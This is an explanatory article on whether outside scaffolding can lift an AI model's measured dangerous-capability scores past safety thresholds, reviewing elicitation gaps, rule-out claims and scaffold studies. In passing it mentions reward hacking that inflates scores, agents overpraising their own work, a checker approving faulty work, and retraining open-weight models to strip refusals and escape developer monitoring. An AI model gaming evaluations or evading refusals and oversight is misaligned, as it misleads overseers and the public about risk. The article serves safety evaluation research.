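# Whether third parties can readily access stronger scaffolding that would raise a model's measured capabilities above a threshold

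## What are scaffolding and capability thresholds?

A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. To repair a program or probe a computer network, it needs ordinary software that gives it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Engineers call that software a scaffold, or harness, and call the model and its scaffold together an agent. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion. A capability threshold is a level of such ability at which a law or a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A developer whose tests place a model below the threshold can release it without those safeguards.

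Those tests measure an agent, though, and the same model can score differently in a different scaffold. Many people outside the company also build scaffolds. If theirs are better than the one tested, the developer's report may describe a weaker system than the public can assemble.

### One task through a simple scaffold

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. One example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

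The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model can use (one of which runs commands on the user's computer), a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. The model cannot open files itself, so it generates a structured request, known as a tool call, for the command that prints README.md. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. With the README in its input, the model may next generate a tool call to read some source code or write the diagram. The cycle repeats until the model generates an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call.

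Each new query includes the whole history, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (the small pieces into which software cuts text) it can handle in one query. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exceed this limit, so the scaffold has to keep the prompt within it.

Some researchers reserve "scaffold" for what a programmer sets up before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason to drop the distinction: the harness keeps rebuilding the prompt and tool list during the run, so setup continues after the model starts running.

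### What a stronger scaffold adds

An engineering post from Anthropic on long-running coding agents shows what people add to the plain loop. Its engineer gave a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker to a single agent and to a three-agent scaffold, both running Claude Opus 4.5. In the larger scaffold, a planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, and a second agent built the program in stages. A third agent clicked through the running program as a user would, graded each stage against criteria agreed beforehand (27 for one stage), and sent failed work back with a list of faults. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game in it did not respond to input. The larger scaffold produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

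This example covers only one prompt, and the engineer who built the scaffold judged the results, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure its effect. The mechanism is still plausible. The engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is easier to make a separate checking agent strict than to make the building agent self-critical. The checking agent still needed several rounds of tuning, because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

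OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler one. When the prompt gets too long for the context window, many scaffolds use compaction, replacing the earlier part with a summary so the agent can continue. Another method is the context reset, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty window and a handover note. Anthropic's engineer needed resets for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because even with compaction it tended to wrap up its work too soon as the window filled.

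Adding parts to a scaffold does not always improve a model's results. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with very long inputs, found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower inside Anthropic's own agent scaffold than without it. On tasks about course quizzes and assignments, the model launched many subagents (further copies of itself) to collect information but did not give them the tools to do so. This used up much of its context, and it had to start again and eventually made up some of the details. Small changes to a scaffold can also affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a short added instruction to stop and report difficulties raised average scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) but had no consistent effect on a third.

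Whether one scaffold is stronger than another depends on the model and the kind of task, so it has to be tested. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) counts five standard components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Switching each on or off gives 2⁵ = 32 scaffolds, even with the prompt wording fixed, and each further component doubles the number.

### Other ways to raise a score

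Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, and scaffolding and fine-tuning are two ways of doing it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Scaffolding does not change the weights. *SIA* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting every part of the agent that is fixed code as scaffold. A larger token budget lets the same agent read and write more text before it reaches the test's limit, without changing the weights or the code. A better model has a new set of weights, and a developer would normally do a new assessment of it.

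These four things are separate in principle, but a stronger scaffold usually needs a larger token budget because a planner and a checker both use tokens. A test that capped each attempt at the number of tokens a single agent uses would stop the three-part scaffold long before it finished. If the budget isn't fixed, a comparison of two scaffolds also reflects the difference in their budgets.

The boundary between scaffold and model also shifts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), observes that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and checking into the model's weights, so the model can do work that once needed a scaffold. In a small example from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets because it wrapped up early, but Opus 4.5 did not, and the resets became "dead weight". An outside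 scaffold that greatly helped last year's model may therefore add nothing to this year's. Training can also make a model better suited to a particular scaffold. *LOCA-bench* found differences between its own version of a tool-calling method and Anthropic's, and suggests, but could not confirm, that Anthropic's version is closer to the scaffold in which the company trained Claude. If so, the developer starts with an advantage over outsiders who build their own.

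### From a score to a rule-out claim

A rule-out claim is a developer's claim that its tests show a model is below a capability threshold. Policies usually state thresholds in words. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, for example, is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Nobody can test that directly before a release, so the developer picks tasks that any system with the ability should be able to do and sets a passing score. If the model doesn't reach that score, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability.

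The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the test report published with the model) shows how close a model's scores can be to the lines a developer sets. On a set of 45 hard programming tasks, a checkpoint for a lower level of autonomy than AI R&D-4, the line was an average above 50%. The model solved 21, or about 47%, and solving two more would have put it above the line. On a suite of research tasks meant to rule out AI R&D-4 itself, the line was 0.6 and the model scored 0.604. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below AI R&D-4, partly because none of the 18 staff members it surveyed thought the model could do the whole job. But it added that models with "highly effective scaffolding" might not be very far from the threshold. For elicitation, the testers had revised prompts after failures and tried self-reflection and external memory. They had also tested helpful-only versions of the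 model, which lack the trained refusals that could hide an ability. Most of the surveyed staff would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, the harness they used it in.

The weak point in the reasoning is the step "this model does not pass", because the developer has seen only that the model did not pass with one scaffold and one token budget. Let *S(m, h, b)* be the share of tasks that model *m* solves with scaffold *h* and token budget *b*. The test measures *S(m, h₀, b₀)*, the score with the scaffold and budget that the testers chose. The rule-out claim is about the maximum of *S* over all the scaffolds and budgets that matter for the risk, which is at least the measured score if the testers' own setup is among them. The difference between the maximum and the measured score is the elicitation gap. The claim is true only if the measured score plus the gap stays under the threshold.

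In this sense a test score is a lower bound on capability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators say so whenever performance is still rising at the largest budget they tried. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the same reason for taking elicitation seriously: without it, testers may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. But a score can be too high, and so not a lower bound, if the model exploited a flaw in a task or its scoring (reward hacking) or met the answers in training. Scores also vary by chance. If 100 tasks stand in for a wider class, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

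Evaluators sometimes choose a modest scaffold on purpose. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in the same simple code and avoids commercial products such as Claude Code, because those change between releases and would make scores impossible to reproduce. This is sensible for ranking models but a poor basis for concluding that a model falls below a capability threshold, since a scaffold chosen for fairness may lack a feature that a given model needs.

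Fewer claims now rest on a single cut-off. METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that for Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the automated tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed, stating that the new model was no more capable overall. Both approaches can still miss capabilities that stronger scaffolding would reveal, because staff judge a model using the scaffolds they happen to have, and a comparison repeats anything the earlier assessment missed.

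### An invented case, and five conditions

Suppose a developer uses a test with 100 tasks and sets its policy's threshold at 50% solved. It reports that its new model solved 38% in a plain single-agent loop, which is 12 percentage points below the threshold. The policy has no safety margin, but a more cautious one might require scores to be a minimum distance below the threshold to allow for what the test may have missed.

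After release, third parties can run the model: end users, companies that build products on it, researchers, and possibly misuse actors, who would use it to cause serious harm. One researcher adds a planner and a checker and gets 53%. She is now a concerned party, meaning someone outside the evaluation who believes it understated the model's capability. An external evaluator, by contrast, is an independent body to which the developer gives access for testing. Her 53% alone does not refute the report, because outside scaffolding undermines it only if five conditions hold.

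1. A stronger scaffold exists. It has to get more than 38% from this model on tasks of this kind, and a long list of components is no evidence that it does.
2. Third parties can get it at realistic cost, counting the labour of building and tuning it as well as the price of the tokens. The answer depends on who they are, since, as AISI notes, malicious actors differ in technical skill, in knowledge of the subject and in computing resources.
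3. It works with the model version that third parties can reach. If the 38% came from a helpful-only model and the public version refuses half the tasks, a scaffold that scores well in the laboratory may do little outside it.
4. It lifts real capability past the threshold. A rise to 45% would show that the test was weak and leave its conclusion standing. A rise to 53% that shrinks to 44% once someone removes the reward hacking would do the same. OpenAI cites a case in which METR's review of such successes cut one estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities, the length of task it could handle, from about 13 hours to about 6.
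5. The developer's evaluation should have allowed for it. That turns on what the law or the company's own policy required of the test, and on what the developer could have known when it ran it.

The 12-point distance is not a comfortable margin, because Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the choice among three scaffolds moved some models' scores by more than 12 points, though it moved others' by much less. The last condition differs from the rest, which an experiment or a price list could settle. If a scaffold that nobody could have foreseen appears six months after release and raises the model's score to 53%, the claim that the model is below the threshold becomes false, although the developer may have tested it properly. A developer that ignored a free and well-known scaffold tested the model badly, even if that scaffold raises the score to only 45%.

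## How much can better scaffolding raise a score?

When researchers have changed only the scaffold, the measured effect has ranged from no detectable difference to a jump in score from 17.5% to 98%. The largest gains occur when the weaker scaffold did not give the model something it needed, such as a record of its own reasoning. On ordinary programming tasks, two competent scaffolds usually differ by a few percentage points, which is often no more than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold.

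### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the predictions before collecting any data.

ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, is the basic agent loop. Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles: splitting up the task, carrying out the pieces and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan before it has any tools, then carries it out under a fresh prompt. The table shows the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures leave out runs that a software fault ended early.

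| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting those runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The fault was an error code from Anthropic's interface that the client software could not read. It mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so counting the lost runs as wrong answers lowers their scores because of a bug outside the scaffolds. Without the lost runs, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of Level 2 with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, which is the 28-point gap. But excluding those runs assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, and they may not have, because the bug came up when the model fetched web pages and questions that need a lot of browsing may be harder than average. If every lost run would have failed,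 the gap is 14 points. The real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so Opus's gap reflects both the loop and the tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the tools caused much of the gap. The effect of the loop is clearer for Gemini, which solved 86.0% of Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of about 11 points with the same tools.

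Starace switched off reasoning mode, in which a model generates lengthy reasoning before it answers, because its cost was hard to predict. A separate planning stage may add less when a model's private reasoning already includes planning, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on. Starace also did the study alone, as an independent researcher, so a replication by another team would be very useful.

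A larger budget does not explain the gains. At Level 2, planner-then-executor averaged 6.4 tool calls and 2,900 output tokens per attempt, compared with 22 calls and 4,800 tokens for ReAct. Not every model gained. Haiku, the weakest model, solved only 22.6% of the easier questions with planner-then-executor, its worst scaffold on those questions.

### Large gaps elsewhere

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, scored by running each project's own tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the comparison used three scaffolds, and scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. The comparison was meant to test scaffolds rather than token budgets,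 although different scaffolds use tokens at different rates. Epoch AI has since made large upgrades to its own scaffold and rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Leaderboards for similar tests show gaps of the same size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's own score differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher in a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than in a public research scaffold. Different teams with different engineering budgets built these scaffolds, so the leaderboards cannot show which parts of a scaffold produced the gains.

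The largest gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the history when it gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

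Those two scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. The difference was 45 points when both harnesses used the "high" setting and 80 points when both used "low" (17.5% against 98.0%). The model scored at least 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. The Provider Adapter also cost less than the Standard harness at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved at a given setting.

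News coverage soon confused the effect of the scaffold with the progress of the models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore improved on Sol by about 55 points in the same harness, and the remaining 37 or so points of the apparent jump came from the scaffold.

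### Where the gains come from

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol did badly because the official scaffold deleted its private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning, and using compaction instead of deleting old messages, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

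OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has no such interest, and its later test of Astra also supports OpenAI's explanation. Compaction also matters in cybersecurity, an area where developers set capability thresholds. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing a model's ability to break in, when the scaffold used compaction. OpenAI concludes that testing without compaction would underestimate some models.

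These fixes work partly because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning messages in the conversation, so a scaffold that deletes them puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Epoch AI cites a similar finding from another developer, MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one that most evaluators use.

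Tools are another source of gains. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process improved a scaffold that started with only a command line. The resulting scaffold reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When the experimenters separated the components, they found that the gain came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. The system prompt, which contains the scaffold's standing instructions, did not produce the improvement by itself.

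A scaffold can also help a model recover from its mistakes, which matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a checker catches half of the errors in time, the success rate at each step rises only to 97.5%, but the chance of finishing rises to about 60%. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a checker that uses the same model will miss some of the same things. One of Starace's measurements is consistent with it. When a tool call failed during a Level 2 attempt, the attempt still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct and 57% with planner-actor-rater.

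Some scaffolds raise the score by doing part of the task themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and accuracy rose with the share of questions that fixed code answered in place of the weaker model (a correlation of 0.72). The added ability came from the strong models that wrote the code, not from the weaker ones. Such a gain still counts toward a capability threshold if outsiders can get the scaffold, because someone misusing the model cares about what the whole system can do. It counts for less if only someone who already knows how to do the dangerous task could write the scaffold.

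Using several scaffolds can also help, because they succeed on different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source coding agents on 300 bug reports, all running GPT-4o, an older model. The best agent fixed 147 of the bugs, and 184 were fixed by at least one of the five. Someone who can recognise a correct result could run all five and keep whatever works. This would take about five times the budget, but five runs of one scaffold would also fix more bugs than a single run, so the extra 37 fixes are not all due to using different scaffolds.

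A larger token budget can raise a score without any change to the scaffold. OpenAI reports that in AISI's cyber range tests, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't give the starting level, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the percentage-point figures above. A larger budget and a better scaffold probably also work together, since extra tokens help little if the scaffold fails to keep track of the work over a long run.

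### Evidence that scaffolds matter little

Scores also differ between runs of the same agent, which weakens most of these comparisons. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup varied by as much as 6 points. The problem is worse on small benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 26.7 points. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

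In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They repeated at least one run for every model, so they could compare the difference in scores between scaffolds with the difference between runs on the same scaffold.

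On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share that changed when the same scaffold was run again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Liu and Han also compared scaffolds on 445 easier tasks using four of the models, and in eight of twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference between scaffolds larger than 5 points. Averaged over those four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

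OpenCode was an exception in two cases. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit the output length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved more of the hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent did, with 27 of 45 in both of its runs compared with 21 and 20.

This is the best evidence for small effects, partly because it uses products that anyone might use. But all the coding tasks are repairs to existing programs, and the agents had no web access. (Liu and Han discarded early runs with web access because 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix.) There are also only 45 tasks, so a real difference of a dozen points would show up only about half the time.

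Minimal scaffolds do well elsewhere too. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that mini-SWE-agent, at roughly 100 lines, has reported scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The developers reported those scores themselves, for different models at different dates, so they show only that a very small scaffold can get a respectable score. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which kept the model fixed and found no significant gain, though token use nearly doubled.

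*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares the effects of model and scaffold across many benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, while the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.087, about a fifth of that. But this method gives each scaffold a single average effect for all models. A scaffold that raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10 would appear to have no effect, and Liu and Han's exceptions are of this kind.

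In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored about 60,000 responses from six models, with and without scaffolds, on safety benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and flattery of the user. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the score by less than a point. A third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points, mainly because the workers no longer saw the multiple-choice options. On the flattery test, that scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

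Gringras's averages are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a model can answer these questions in one reply, so they barely test its ability to carry out a long task. The results also show that an average can hide large effects on individual models, which matters because a rule-out claim always concerns a single model.

### Do commercial agents beat evaluators' scaffolds?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It usually runs models in one of two scaffolds of its own. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It says that METR does not test models inside them and that METR's scaffold is "almost certainly worse". If this were right, METR's figures would understate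 what ordinary users can do with the models.

The factual part of the charge is wrong. In the comments under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a member of METR replied that the group had tested both products, and METR had published a comparison. The post also mistakenly calls METR's scaffold "Inspect", which is AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. METR runs two scaffolds in it, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action.

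METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with earlier runs in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with earlier runs in Triframe. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds (8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5), so only the scaffold changed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random samples drawn from the results, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if there is a real difference, it probably favours Triframe, METR's own scaffold.

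The researcher made some sensible checks. When a commercial agent did much worse than expected, they checked the records for technical faults and rescored answers that the grading code had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. In case Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, they also gave it 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

Still, METR tested Codex and Claude Code more or less as they come. Both are designed for a person to check in from time to time, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the absent user further help, and Opus in Claude Code once followed its own four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution when it could have started again. METR's researcher thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make them moderately better. The researcher also thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of the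 model better suited to the scaffold, might do much better in it, though probably not well enough to double the time horizon. A smaller gain is still possible and would matter near a threshold, but METR's margins of error may be too wide to detect it.

Epoch AI holds that assessing the limits of a model's ability requires leading commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code, and OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least as a baseline. But Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent. Every scaffold in that comparison solved more than 93% of the 391 tasks.

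The critic's claim that an evaluator's scaffold is "almost certainly worse" than the developer's does not hold for the models METR compared on automatically scored programming tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can be much worse in other circumstances. The gap there arose because the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize intended so that every company's models would run under the same minimal conditions. Whether a scaffold keeps the information the model needs matters more than whether a company sells it.

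### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Many people expect scaffolding to add less as models improve, since training now teaches models to do some of the planning and checking that scaffolds once supplied. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* suggests that stronger models may also work out on their own the task-specific procedures that developers now write. If so, developers could worry less about third-party scaffolding with each new model.

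Epoch AI found that scaffolds affect weaker models most. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, adding a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success rates of two weaker models on the easiest tasks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that stronger target models had less room for improvement and a greater risk that the scaffold would spoil answers they already had right.

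The broadest evidence comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3.8-27B scored between 25.9 and 65.1 depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, scored between 66.5 and 73.1.

But those scores give partial credit. The share of tasks that Sol completed in full still varied by 9.1 points between scaffolds, and for two other models it varied by 13.5. Full completion is closer to what a threshold usually concerns, since an attacker who completes only half the steps of an intrusion may not get in. Part of this variation is chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and noise alone would produce a gap between the best and worst of seven results. To estimate what a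 careful user could gain, they also chose a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and applied it to another. This raised full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one scaffold for all models.

The data did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would show smaller gaps. Among Anthropic's models, the gap did fall on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. If the lost runs are counted as wrong, these become 20, 10 and 14, so Opus no longer gains most, but the gap still does not fall steadily as capability rises. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had the smallest gap at Level 2, so which company made the model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

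GPT-6 Astra is a clearer counterexample because it is one of the strongest models available and has the largest gap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* also found that control code written specially for ARC-AGI-3 still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. One software vendor claims a much larger gain in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 is reported to score 99.95% in the vendor's scaffold, compared with 30.16% officially, but the higher figure is the vendor's own.

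Comparisons with older models can make the gap between scaffolds seem to shrink faster than it does. Starace cites an estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Opus 5.5's score on the same benchmark differs by only about 2 points between scaffolds, but it already solves around 95% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could add at most about 5 points.

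The arithmetic of long tasks explains how both patterns can be true. In the earlier example, a stronger model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 20-step task 82% of the time. A checker that catches half of its errors would raise this to 90%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 24 for the weaker model. On a 100-step task, the same checker would raise the stronger model's success rate from 37% to 61%, which is again a gain of 24 points. Scaffolding therefore helps a better model less on older, easier tasks, but still helps as much on tasks it can barely do. Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, so a developer cannot count on a smaller gap with its next model.

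## Can third parties readily get stronger scaffolding?

People outside an AI company can download programming scaffolds that do about as well as the best ones researchers have compared, and one attempt at a hard task costs between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. A scaffold that clearly beats a competent test setup is harder to get. In the best-documented cases, a skilled person or a small team spent weeks or months building one, but when they published the code, anyone could copy it for almost nothing.

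### What "readily" depends on

To use a stronger scaffold, a person needs money for tokens, the skill to build or adapt the software, time to do it, permission to use the model, and a version of the model that has the ability in question. Some of these can replace others. A person who can't program can hire someone who can, and free code saves months of work. Permission and the right version of the model are harder to replace, because a larger budget will not get an outsider a helpful-only model that the developer keeps to itself.

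A software company or a criminal group that employs programmers can easily build a scaffold that takes a professional programmer two weeks, but a lone beginner may never get it working.

Third parties can need less time to scaffold a new model than it may seem, because they can develop the scaffold on earlier models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that an independent researcher built alone. Land developed the design over several months on earlier models, then assembled the final system with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December 2025. Developers therefore can't assume that outsiders will start from nothing when a new model is released.

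### From a download to stolen weights

Scaffolds fall into five grades, according to what a person must do to get one.

| Grade | Example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the model's developer | Codex, Claude Code | An account |
| Open-source agent | OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent | An account and basic technical skill |
| Published design that others must rebuild | Google's Project Naptime | Skilled work, perhaps for weeks or months |
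| Private system | OpenAI's internal test scaffolds | The owner's cooperation, or theft |
| System that needs the model's weights | A model retrained to remove its refusals | Open or stolen weights, and suitable hardware |

The first two grades cover most of what researchers have measured. Barbaste and colleagues studied agents from four model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) and seven open-source agents. They also published a 90-line scaffold that a programmer can copy and extend. Unpublished code does not always stay private. Anthropic has not released the source code of Claude Code, but Barbaste and colleagues read a circulating copy.

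Good features spread quickly between these products. Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight agents in April and July 2026 and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's names for the points where users can insert their own commands, and had added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions. OpenHands could run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside itself. A developer whose product has a useful feature that the open-source agents lack may keep that advantage for only a few months.

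Rebuilding a published design takes more effort, since descriptions often leave things out. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a score of 65.4% for an agent in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the programming and OpenAI's o1 chose among the results. The company, which sells coding tools, had to work out its own version of an unpublished planning tool, but it built the agent with models that anyone could pay to use.

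Developers and third parties both have private scaffolds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions that the company tested its models o3 and o4-mini with an internal scaffold for editing and debugging files. If that scaffold was stronger than any outside OpenAI, the test overstated what third parties could get the models to do, which is the safer error. But a developer can't test with a third party's private scaffold if it doesn't know the scaffold exists.

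Some systems combine a scaffold with changes to the model itself. For a 2024 programming olympiad, OpenAI gave o1 extra training and wrapped it in software that generated 10,000 candidate solutions per problem and picked 50 to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this system scored 213 points, compared with 156 when the 50 were picked at random. An outsider without the weights could have written the selection software but not done the training. The next model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems with a much simpler selection rule.

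Most people can't reach the last grade when the developer keeps the weights secret. But anyone with the hardware can retrain an open-weight model such as gpt-oss to remove refusals and run it without an account. The developer then can't monitor or slow its use, or withdraw the model, so users are limited only by money, skill and time.

### What an attempt costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports the cost of running one open-source scaffold on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved 46% for $162.93, or about $3.30 per task. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% for $1,599.90, or $32 per task. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results, since the small model o4-mini also solved 54%, for $259.20.

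Those are 2025 prices for older models. For a newer model, the limits that Epoch AI sets on its own runs give a rough ceiling on cost. Each attempt may use up to 2 million ordinary tokens and 20 million cached tokens, which are parts of the prompt that the provider has already processed and sells at a discount. Prices vary by model, but if ordinary tokens cost $10 per million and cached tokens $1, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost 2 × $10 + 20 × $1 = $40. At the same assumed prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the AISI cyber range tests, would cost $190 if nine tenths of the tokens were cached.

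Stronger scaffolds often cost more because they make more attempts. Land's system generated up to 29 answers to each puzzle, then ran the model three more times to judge them. GPT-5.2 by itself cost $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system cost ten to twenty times as much, at $19.69 in Land's own run and $38.99 in the official one, but that is still a small sum for one puzzle.

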